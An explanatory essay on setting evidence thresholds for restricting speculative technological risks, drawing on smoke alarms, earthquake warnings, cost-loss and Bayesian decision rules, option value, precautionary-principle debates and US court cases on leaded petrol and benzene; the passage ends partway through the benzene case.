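# How Much Evidence Should Trigger Action on Speculative Technological Risks

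## What an evidence threshold is

An *evidence threshold* is the strength of evidence at which a decision-maker will restrict an activity. Governments, companies and scientists sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a technology that might do grave harm but has not yet hurt anyone. If they wait for proof, the harm may happen first, but if they act early, they may deprive people of something useful to prevent a danger that does not exist. The threshold is hardest to set for a *speculative risk*, a harm that somebody has argued is possible but nobody has observed, and which may turn out to be real or imaginary.

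The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this old problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed in the meantime.

The two mistakes look different to the person deciding. In the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then director of the European Environment Agency, observed that prevention usually has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and later. That would push decision-makers towards waiting, and the agency's case studies, on asbestos and overfishing among other things, include many delays. But because the editors chose well-known hazards, the collection is good evidence that people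 ignore early warnings that are right, but not evidence of how often early warnings are wrong.

### The setting on a smoke alarm

A household smoke alarm applies an evidence threshold automatically. *How Do Smoke Detectors Work?*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, describes the photoelectric type, in which a beam of light crosses a small chamber. Smoke particles reflect some of the light onto a sensor, and the alarm sounds when that light reaches a certain level. The other common type runs a tiny electric current through the air and sounds when particles reduce the current below a certain level. Both types detect particles rather than fire itself, and toasters produce particles too. An engineer had to choose how many particles are enough to sound the alarm.

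The smoke particles are a *warning sign*, an observation made before the feared harm that raises its estimated probability. If the family has agreed that everyone leaves the house when the alarm sounds, the sound is also a *trigger*, a stated finding or event with a stated response. Every decision-maker has an evidence threshold, including the many who have never written one down, but a trigger exists only if somebody stated it beforehand. *Lead time* is the interval between a warning sign and the harm it points to. In this example, it is the minutes between the first smoke and the point when nobody can cross the hallway.

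A *false alarm* is a restriction on a technology for a risk that later proves not to exist or to be minor. A *missed alarm* is a real risk that went unrestricted although warning signs were available. Harms that gave no recognizable warning don't count as missed alarms, because a lower threshold would not have caught them.

Making a smoke alarm more sensitive reduces the risk of missing a fire but increases false alarms. NIST explains that an alarm that responds to almost any smoke will also respond to cooking and dust. A less sensitive alarm may sound too late in a real fire, or not at all.

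Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, quantified the same trade-off. They tested a hypothetical warning system that knew every earthquake's size and position perfectly on ten million simulated earthquakes. The only remaining uncertainty was how hard the ground would shake at one user's site, since actual shaking typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two. The user in their example suffers damage when the shaking exceeds a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, and can choose how probable such shaking must be before taking action.

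| Chance of damaging shaking at which the user acts | Share of alerts that prove false | Share of damaging earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

In the top row, a user who insists on near-certainty gets hardly any false alerts, but also hardly any useful ones. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and a few of the small ones shake a site much harder than expected. Those few account for most of the damaging shaking, and the forecast probability for each of them was low. The percentages do not transfer to technologies, because there is no comparable catalogue of ten million technologies. But a stricter standard of evidence still means fewer false alarms and more missed harms, and it can miss nearly all of them if most real harms look improbable in advance.

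Changing the detector's setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a detector that is better at telling fire from burnt toast. Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of defences such as pain and fear, argues in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) that the more information there is to separate danger from noise, the fewer false alarms a given level of safety requires. Research can provide that information about a suspected technology, but it may use up the lead time that made the warning valuable.

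False alarms from smoke detectors can lead to missed fires, because people respond by disabling the device. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports a 2010 survey of American households whose smoke alarm had gone off in the previous year. Of these households, 63% said that ordinary cooking, smoking or steam had set off the most recent alarm, and 5% said that it had alerted them to a real fire. Between 2012 and 2016, alarms failed to sound in about 25,700 American home fires a year that were large enough to set them off. The most common reason, in 43% of failures, was a missing or disconnected battery. Fire departments don't record why the battery was missing or disconnected, so the share due to annoyance is uncertain, but Ahrens considers unwanted alarms a frequent cause.

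A successful warning can also look just like a false one. In the same survey, 22% said that the alarm had warned them of something that could have become a fire. They took the pan off the stove, and no fire followed. Similarly, if no disaster follows a restriction on a technology, the restriction may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Finding out whether the danger was real requires experiments or observation of places that did not restrict the technology.

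### Probability, evidence and the cost of being wrong

People who disagree about thresholds often fail to distinguish how probable a harm is, how good the evidence for that probability is, and how bad it would be to act needlessly or fail to act when necessary.

Two harms can have the same estimated probability, such as one in ten, but rest on very different evidence. For an earthquake, the figure comes from large databases of measured shaking. For an untried technology, it might be the average guess of a dozen experts, and one good experiment could move it to one in two or one in a thousand. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the terms decision theorists use for these situations. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but have only rough probabilities or none.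 Under "ignorance", they don't know all the possible outcomes. Most technologies suspected of causing harm fall between risk and uncertainty.

The bioethicist David Resnik calls a threat plausible when scientific arguments support it, for instance because it fits what researchers already know or resembles an earlier case. Everybody may still think a plausible threat is almost impossible, so plausibility is a reason to consider a threat but not an estimate of its probability.

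Separating evidence from probability also shows why the common claim that there is "no evidence" of danger is ambiguous. It can mean that people looked hard and found nothing, which lowers the probability of danger, or that nobody looked, which leaves the probability unchanged. Jiménez Beltrán wrote that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm helped delay prevention in most of the European Environment Agency's cases. The quality of evidence can also vary widely within one field. For AI, Bengio and colleagues find robust data on harms from AI-generated media, while the case for dangers from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

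The burden of acting is also a separate consideration. Ducking under a desk takes a few seconds, whereas an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, according to a figure Minson and colleagues cite. A schoolchild and a reactor operator can therefore receive the same forecast, trust it equally, and be right to respond differently. For the same reason, people who agree on every fact about a technology can still disagree about restricting it.

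In an extreme case Nesse describes, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal does best to run whenever the chance of a lion is at least 1%. If the chance is exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 flights will be unnecessary, but running is still sensible. Advocates of precaution like this argument, but Nesse says it applies only when responding does little harm and failing to respond to a real threat does a great deal. People often disagree about how much harm halting a technology would do.

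Some defenders of precaution have wanted the harm a mistake could cause to affect the probability estimate. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts a person's beliefs about the world. A reply associated with Stephen John is that science and regulation have different aims. Scientists searching for truth try above all to avoid asserting a connection that does not exist (a false positive, or type I error). Regulators trying to prevent injury may have more to fear from overlooking a connection that does exist (a false negative, or type II error).

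Both sides have a point, and the three-way separation makes their points compatible. Harris and Holm's objection applies to inflating an estimate, not to acting on a low one. A regulator can believe that a chemical has a 5% chance of causing cancer, say so in public, and restrict it anyway because the cancers would be much worse than the restriction.

### What the precautionary principle leaves open

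The *precautionary principle*, the best-known answer to the question of when to act, is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved it. Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration bars states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect. Neither wording contains a threshold. The Rio text rules out demanding complete certainty before acting, but it allows any lower standard, from a hunch to near-proof. The economist Alan Randall wrote out the general form of such rules. When the evidence for a threat is stronger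 than some level E, and the threat is graver than some level T, decision-makers should choose a remedy that goes further than some level R. The principle leaves others to set the values of E, T and R.

Randall would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce new evidence, such as a pause during which laboratories run tests. The philosopher Daniel Steel would choose a safety target and then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that does not also rule out the precaution itself. This condition matters because precautions carry speculative risks of their own, so a standard low enough to justify banning anything would also justify banning them. Choosing the safety target is still a value judgment.

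Shifting the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce the evidence, does not settle the threshold either. The Wingspread group placed that duty on whoever proposes the activity. Critics took this to mean proving absolute safety, which nobody can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a more reasonable reading, that proponents must show safety to some standard, but this again leaves the standard unspecified. Requiring a company to show that a product is safe before selling it does give the company a reason to investigate, whereas letting it sell the product until someone else proves harm gives it a reason not to.

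### Four past cases, and the AI version

In each of the four debates below, people argued about restrictions before anyone had observed the feared harm. The kind of evidence they had differed from one debate to the next.

| Technology | Feared harm | Years | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | An altered microbe escapes and spreads disease | 1973 to the early 1980s | Suspicion, which experiments later tested |
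| CFCs (gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) | Loss of the ozone layer, and more skin cancer | 1974 to 1987 | A predicted chemical mechanism |
| Nanotechnology (materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre) | Lung disease and other injury from tiny particles | Early 2000s onward | Likeness to known hazards |
| Gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus or bacterium more dangerous) | A pandemic that begins with a laboratory escape | 2011 onward | Records of laboratory accidents, and disputed risk estimates |

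Developers of advanced AI have begun to use *early-warning indicators*, which are measurements chosen in advance because they should change before harm occurs. One example is a model's score on a test of skills useful for building a weapon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level of ability before the next full assessment. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for what its researchers consider intolerable.

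## Calculating how much evidence is enough

The simplest way to calculate an evidence threshold comes from weather forecasting. A council that grits its roads pays for the grit whether or not ice forms, while one that leaves them bare loses nothing on a mild night but a great deal on an icy one. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on the value of forecasts to their users, traces this "cost-loss model" to Ångström in 1922. The same calculation works for a technology suspected of being dangerous if someone can at least roughly estimate the danger and the cost of restricting it.

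### The cost-loss rule

Call the probability that the danger is real p, and the loss it would cause if nobody did anything L. A restriction costs C and averts a share e of that loss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. Restricting has an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L, because the decision-maker pays C for certain and, if the danger is real, still suffers the part of the loss that the restriction fails to avert. Restricting is cheaper when

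C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL).

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would avert 80% of a $100 billion loss. The threshold is then 1/80, or 1.25%. Someone who is 98% sure that the technology is harmless should still restrict it, because a 2% chance of harm is above the threshold.

The threshold is only as reliable as the three numbers behind it. If the restriction costs 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12.5%. If it costs 1 but averts only a fifth of the loss, perhaps because companies can move the work abroad, the threshold is 5%. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to bridges. A collapse usually costs far more than a closure, so the method triggers a warning while the risk of failure is still fairly low. The paper cautions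 that its threshold is not a universal recommendation, because the costs vary by region.

In practice, people find the losses harder to write down than the rule. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extended the rule to several levels of warning. The forecaster calculates the expected loss from each possible warning across the possible weather outcomes and issues the warning with the lowest. They consider the table of losses the most difficult and most important part, and they argue that an agency's position is hard to defend if it can't state its losses and let outsiders criticise them. The designers of the UK Met Office tool they examined had set a threshold without writing down which losses would justify it. When Economou and colleagues supplied losses for a typical user and tested both systems on rainfall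 in Devon, the Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings than theirs.

### What one warning does to the probability

Applying the rule requires a probability, but evidence usually comes in another form, such as a worrying experiment. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of such evidence. It requires an estimate of the probability from before the warning (the *prior*), how often the warning appears when the danger is real (the hit rate), and how often it appears when there is no danger (the false-alarm rate).

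With a prior of 0.5%, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 500 of every 100,000 technologies would be dangerous, and the warning would appear for 300 of them. It would also appear for 9,950 of the 99,500 harmless ones. So 300 of the 10,250 warnings would be correct, or about 2.9%. That is above the threshold of 1.25%, so one warning is enough to justify the restriction, even though about 97 in 100 such warnings are wrong. If the test gives no warning, the probability of danger falls to about 0.2%, and the restriction isn't justified.

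The weight of a warning depends on the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate, which is 6 here. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a formula for the smallest ratio at which acting on warnings is better than never acting. With the numbers above, that ratio is about 2.5, so even a much less accurate test would be enough. With a prior of 0.1%, however, the ratio would have to be about 12.6. The same warning would raise the probability to only 0.6%, and a second, independent warning would be needed to justify acting. Two studies that share a flawed method are not independent. People who accept the same experiment and the same costs can therefore still disagree if their priors differ, and for a new technology there may be little data with which to settle the prior.

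These calculations minimise the average loss, which suits someone who faces many similar decisions and can absorb a bad outcome. Stephenson also considered a user who wants to limit the worst losses. In an example with one freezing day in 30 and protection that costs a tenth of the damage, the lowest average loss came from accepting false alarms on about 8% of harmless days. To minimise losses in the worst months, the user had to accept them on 23%. On Stephenson's assumptions about the forecasts, the higher rate catches roughly three-quarters of the freezing days instead of about half. Somebody who could not recover from a single catastrophe has a similar reason to act at probabilities below the cost-loss threshold.

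### What waiting is worth

So far the choice has been between restricting now and never restricting. Usually people can also wait, find out more, and restrict only if the danger proves real. Assume for simplicity that research will reveal the truth and costs nothing.

With the probability at 2.9%, restricting now has an expected loss of about 1.59, which combines the certain loss of 1 from the restriction itself with a 2.9% chance of losing the 20 that it can't avert. Waiting avoids the loss of 1 if the technology is harmless, which it very probably is, but a late restriction averts less harm. If the avertable share falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the wait, waiting has an expected loss of about 1.79, so restricting now is better. If the share falls only to 0.7, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.91, so waiting is clearly better. The probability, the stakes and the burden of the restriction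 are the same in both cases, so the choice between them depends on how fast the avertable share falls.

The comparison has a general form. Write d for the share of the loss that becomes unavoidable during the wait. Restricting now is better when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected extra harm from delay, and the right side is the expected saving from not restricting something harmless. Solving for p gives a new threshold for each speed.

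| Share of the loss still avertable after the wait | Probability above which restricting now beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (nothing lost) | None; waiting is never worse |
| 0.7 | 9.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.4% |
| 0 | 1.25% |

The threshold varies more than sevenfold between the second row and the last, while the warning in the example multiplied the probability by less than six. So an argument about how quickly options are disappearing can matter more than one about whether the danger is real, although the latter tends to get more attention.

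Two of the simplifying assumptions make waiting look better than it is. Research often ends without a clear answer, in which case the delay has achieved little. People may also be harmed while the research is going on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast to develop AI, therefore accounts separately for the hazard people face while they are learning.

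The example also counts the whole cost of restriction on the first day, which biases the result against acting early. Suppose instead that the restriction is a *moratorium*, a halt that lasts until some condition is met, and that regulators lift it as soon as research shows the technology to be harmless. If the moratorium has cost only 0.25 by then, the expected cost of acting now drops to about 0.86, which is lower than that of waiting (0.91) even when the options close slowly. A halt that regulators can undo with little loss therefore needs less evidence than a permanent ban, as long as research continues during the halt and regulators do lift it.

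### When the harm is doubling

Delay is especially dangerous when harm grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In the example, 20 of the 100 units of harm are unavoidable at the start. If the unavoidable part doubles every month, it reaches 40 after one month and 80 after two. Waiting one month to learn the truth has an expected loss of 1.20, which is better than the 1.59 from restricting now, but waiting two months raises it to 2.37. The break-even point comes after about six weeks. Each doubling adds as much harm as had already built up, so a delay of the same length can be acceptable early on and ruinous later.

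*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to epidemics. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time officials have good information, the same measures may no longer contain the disease. The case for a strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence for the danger improves. Kolt and colleagues think AI could behave similarly, but this is an analogy, and they do not measure how fast any harm from AI is growing. They do report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Harm might grow more slowly than computing power, or faster, or not at all.

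### Irreversible harms and irreversible restrictions

Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, mostly with forests and pollution in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Neither result requires people to dislike risk. If one choice is permanent and better information is coming, the reversible choice has extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

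OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose owner can either clear it for farming, which is irreversible, or leave it standing and decide later. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it turns out to contain little. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits can therefore preserve the forest in the good case, for 320, and clear it in the bad one, for 140. At even odds, that averages 230, compared with 190 for an owner who commits at the start to never clearing it. An owner who clears it immediately gets the farm income sooner but can never collect the 320.

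Restrictions can be irreversible too, so irreversibility is not always an argument for caution. A country that closes its coal plants, or lets a research field disperse, may not get the money or the people back. The OECD chapter notes that both kinds of irreversibility apply to climate change, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but lets permanent warming build up. The value of waiting is also not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

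It isn't obvious that the prospect of learning should make people more careful. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that use the same possibly toxic substance and face the same risk today, but only one expects its scientists to learn more about the damage. That society has a reason to delay cutting back, because it can later cut back by exactly the right amount. But it also faces a more variable future, since its later exposure will depend on what the scientists find, and that is a reason to build up a reserve by cutting back early.

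Whether the prospect of learning more about a risk justifies more or less prevention now depends on people's attitudes to risk. *Risk aversion* measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and *prudence* measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that, in the main cases they could solve, the prospect of learning justifies more prevention now only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion. In a formula economists often use for preferences, a single number γ (relative risk aversion) determines both quantities, and the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

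In their simulations with γ at 0.5, the best level of early consumption fell from 10 to 4 as the expected amount of learning rose, and to below 2 when the substance could not be removed once it had accumulated. With γ at 2 and the substance removable, more learning raised the best level of early consumption. So "we will know more in ten years" is not, without further argument, a reason for either restraint or delay. Irreversible harm alone does favour caution in their model, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry thought.

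A more recent model, in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), concerns a new technology that keeps improving but might prove harmful. Some industries already using it would be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger only from time passing without a disaster. For instance, if a dangerous technology would cause a disaster about once every ten years on average, someone who put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 10% would lower it to about 4% after ten years without one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as the estimated chance of danger falls.

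Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. But they assume that people learn at the same rate regardless of how many industries use the technology.

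That assumption often fails, because some side effects show up only after millions of people have used a product. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They propose capping how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, with regulators revising the cap as information arrives. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed outcome when regulators don't know what the company has privately learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The proof supports this kind of policy but doesn't specify the speed. To set it, regulators still need a probability and an estimate of the losses.

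### Probabilities nobody can defend

For many speculative risks, no one can justify a single probability such as 0.5%. This doesn't matter if expert estimates run from 2% to 20%, because they all exceed the 1.25% threshold and the simple rule gives the same answer. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the answer depends on whose estimate one accepts, and averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson coined the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such situations like casino games with known odds.

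Toxicologists work around the problem by taking a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it, usually by 100, to get a dose they will accept for people, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The factor of 100 is a cautious default that regulators use until they have better information, not a claim about the true difference.

Another approach ignores probabilities altogether. The *maximin* rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it gives silly results. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second will pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

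- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic threats and not mere possibilities.

These conditions fit buying insurance, Gardiner's everyday example. They are harder to satisfy for a technology that might cure diseases or end poverty, because many people care deeply about those gains. Gardiner thinks disputes over climate policy are really about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. That seems true of new technologies as well, so people who accept maximin would still disagree about whether the second and third conditions hold.

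Two cautious rules can also contradict each other. Hansson describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Scientists disagree over whether the treatment would save the lake, be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. At worst, treatment harms the animals and the lake still dies, a loss of 17, while doing nothing loses at most 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. The *minimax regret* rule instead compares each choice with the best choice in hindsight. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than the best choice and treatment at most 5 worse, so this rule favours treatment. Each rule has defenders who consider it the precautionary one.

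### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The cost-loss threshold falls as the possible loss rises. It was 1.25% for a loss of 100, but with everything else unchanged, it is one in 80 million for a loss of 100 million. Almost any story about disaster would meet that threshold.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave this problem a mathematical form in 2009, in work on climate change. His analysis concerns *fat tails*, which are probabilities that fall slowly as losses get larger. If a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, extreme losses add little to the expected total. If it is only ten times less likely, each step up in size adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit as the analyst includes larger losses. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" showed that limited data about how severe warming could become can produce this kind of tail, and that the expected loss may then be infinite.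 The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem requires special assumptions, including that there is no limit to what people would give up to avoid a small chance of the worst outcomes.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment, "Pascal's mugging", that takes the same reasoning to an absurd conclusion. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of receiving it would make the trade worthwhile in expected value. Critics of precaution use the example against anyone who would restrict a technology because of a remote chance of human extinction.

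One reply is that a claim should become less believable as it becomes more extravagant, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Another is to cap the loss, though a cap set at human extinction would still be very high. A third is that the opposite choice also carries a remote chance of disaster, since the forbidden technology might have prevented an extinction. Gardiner's demand that threats be realistic excludes the mugger. Some defenders of precaution, such as Petrenko and McArthur, rely heavily on that demand, arguing that for the gravest harms the probability becomes almost irrelevant once the threat is scientifically plausible. Their argument depends heavily on the word "plausible", which, as Resnik pointed out, can describe a threat that is almost impossible.

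Physics and temperature records support some chance of the very severe warming in Weitzman's tail, but the only support for the mugger's promise is the mugger's word. A useful check on any argument of this kind is to make the claimed loss a thousand times smaller and ask whether there is still reason to believe in the danger. There will be if a known mechanism or a record of accidents supports the probability.

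### Does precaution forbid everything?

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson found that most versions of the precautionary principle combine the same elements: a threat of harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action in response. Daniel Steel turned these into a template. If a threat meets a stated harm condition, and the evidence meets a stated knowledge condition, then decision-makers should take a stated precaution. The cost-loss rule fills in this template with numbers, using L for the threat, p for the knowledge, and C and e for the precaution. Steel's version also works without numbers. A requirement he calls *proportionality* keeps it from being arbitrary. Under this requirement, a standard must not rule out its own precaution, as mentioned earlier, and decision-makers should choose the cheapest precaution that meets this condition.

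The first part answers an objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous. He argued that governments would be unable to do anything if they had to regulate whatever might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, because regulation creates possible risks too. For example, banning a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with their disease, so the principle forbids both the medicine and the ban.

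The objection succeeds against the principle as Sunstein worded it, which has no threshold for either the harm or the evidence. Alan Randall replied that hardly anyone defends that principle. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the argument also works only if the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal, which they often aren't. Sunstein also argued that weaker versions are trivial, because everyone already agrees that action doesn't require absolute proof. Steel answered that people have repeatedly used the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. He also pointed out that even a weak version rules out decision methods that require precise probabilities.

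Steel also tested the claim of equal dangers against history. He reviewed cases that critics had listed as excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation at all. Where regulators had acted, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as the warning label the United States required on products containing saccharin. He concluded that institutions tend towards delay, since the gains from a technology often go quickly to influential parties while the harms are uncertain or far away. This is better evidence than a list of ignored warnings, because it includes the critics' own examples. But it is little help in judging a particular technology, because restricting that one might be dangerous.

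The cost-loss rule can also include harm that the restriction might cause in a particular case. Suppose the restriction has a probability q of causing another loss M, for instance by keeping a useful drug off the market. Its expected cost is then C + qM, and the threshold becomes (C + qM)/(eL). In the running example, a 1% chance that the restriction causes a loss of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25% to 2.5%. The warning had raised the probability of danger to 2.9%, so restricting is still better than doing nothing. If the chance of that loss is 2%, the threshold rises to 3.75% and doing nothing becomes the better choice.

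## Legal standards for acting before proof

Laws almost always express evidence thresholds in phrases like "reasonable grounds for concern" or "significant risk" rather than as numbers, and officials and judges then decide how much evidence each phrase requires. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee placed some of these phrases on a scale and listed what each had been used to justify.

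| Strength of evidence | Legal wording | What it has justified |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (90–99%) | Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions; accepting a suspected chemical as safe under a 1973 Swedish law |
| Strong (65–90%) | Sufficient scientific evidence | Trade restrictions to protect health, under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Moderate (33–65%) | Balance of probabilities; reasonable grounds for concern | Civil judgments; precautionary measures in the European Union |
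| Weak (10–33%) | Scientific suspicion of risk; available pertinent information | Restricting a chemical under the same Swedish law; provisional trade restrictions under WTO rules |
| Very weak (1–10%) | Low risk | Household fire insurance |

The percentages are Gee's illustrations, and most of these laws contain none. They also conflate the quality of the evidence with the probability of harm. Insurers have excellent evidence that any particular house is unlikely to burn down, so fire insurance is a response to a low probability, not to weak evidence. The scale omits "significant risk", a phrase that became important in American law, perhaps because it describes the size of a danger more than the strength of the evidence for it.

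In 2003, Charles Weiss, a science-policy scholar at Georgetown University, proposed a finer scale that pairs standards of proof from American law with degrees of scientific certainty. Under those legal standards, the state needs more evidence for decisions that affect a person more severely. A police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop somebody in the street but probable cause to make an arrest. Most civil lawsuits require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning better than even odds, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

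The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill recommended the same approach for public health in 1965, in a passage Gee quotes. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. He wanted fair evidence before making a factory change its machine oil, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food. As in the cost-loss rule, the threshold rises as the restriction becomes more burdensome.

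### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "endanger"

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient. By the 1970s, everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in high doses and that cars emitted about 90% of the lead in the air. It was much harder to show that exhaust fumes were making people ill, because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and researchers couldn't find a comparison group that breathed lead-free air.

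The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the agency concluded that lead from exhausts posed a significant risk, particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. Ethyl also argued that harm had to be at least probable.

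In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright noted that a hurricane can endanger a town and then leave it unscathed, so danger doesn't require injury. It doesn't require a fixed probability either, because people can be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser one. Wright described the risk needed to justify regulation as inversely proportional to the harm. Similarly, doubling the possible loss halves the cost-loss threshold.

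Wright relied partly on an earlier case about a mining company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the waste caused cancer. Another appeals court had considered the theory enough to require the company to stop, but allowed it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote.

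In *Ethyl*, the court upheld the EPA's lead limits without demanding "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". It allowed the agency to draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

A different section of the same Act set a higher standard. The EPA could list a pollutant for national air-quality limits only after finding that it actually harmed health. Listing obliged the states to meet the limits on a fixed timetable, with cost a secondary consideration, so Congress wanted firmer evidence before a pollutant was listed. In 1977, Congress chose a forward-looking standard for threats to the ozone layer.

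### Benzene and significant risk

The U.S. Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known to lawyers as the *Benzene* case. Benzene, an industrial chemical also present in petrol, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the federal limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The equipment alone would cost industry about $266 million, and OSHA estimated that 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

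OSHA had little evidence of harm at or below 10 ppm. One study of 594 workers at Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths where researchers expected 0.2, but the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens too. The agency instead relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

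The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for only part of the majority, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk. He wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to pose a significant risk.

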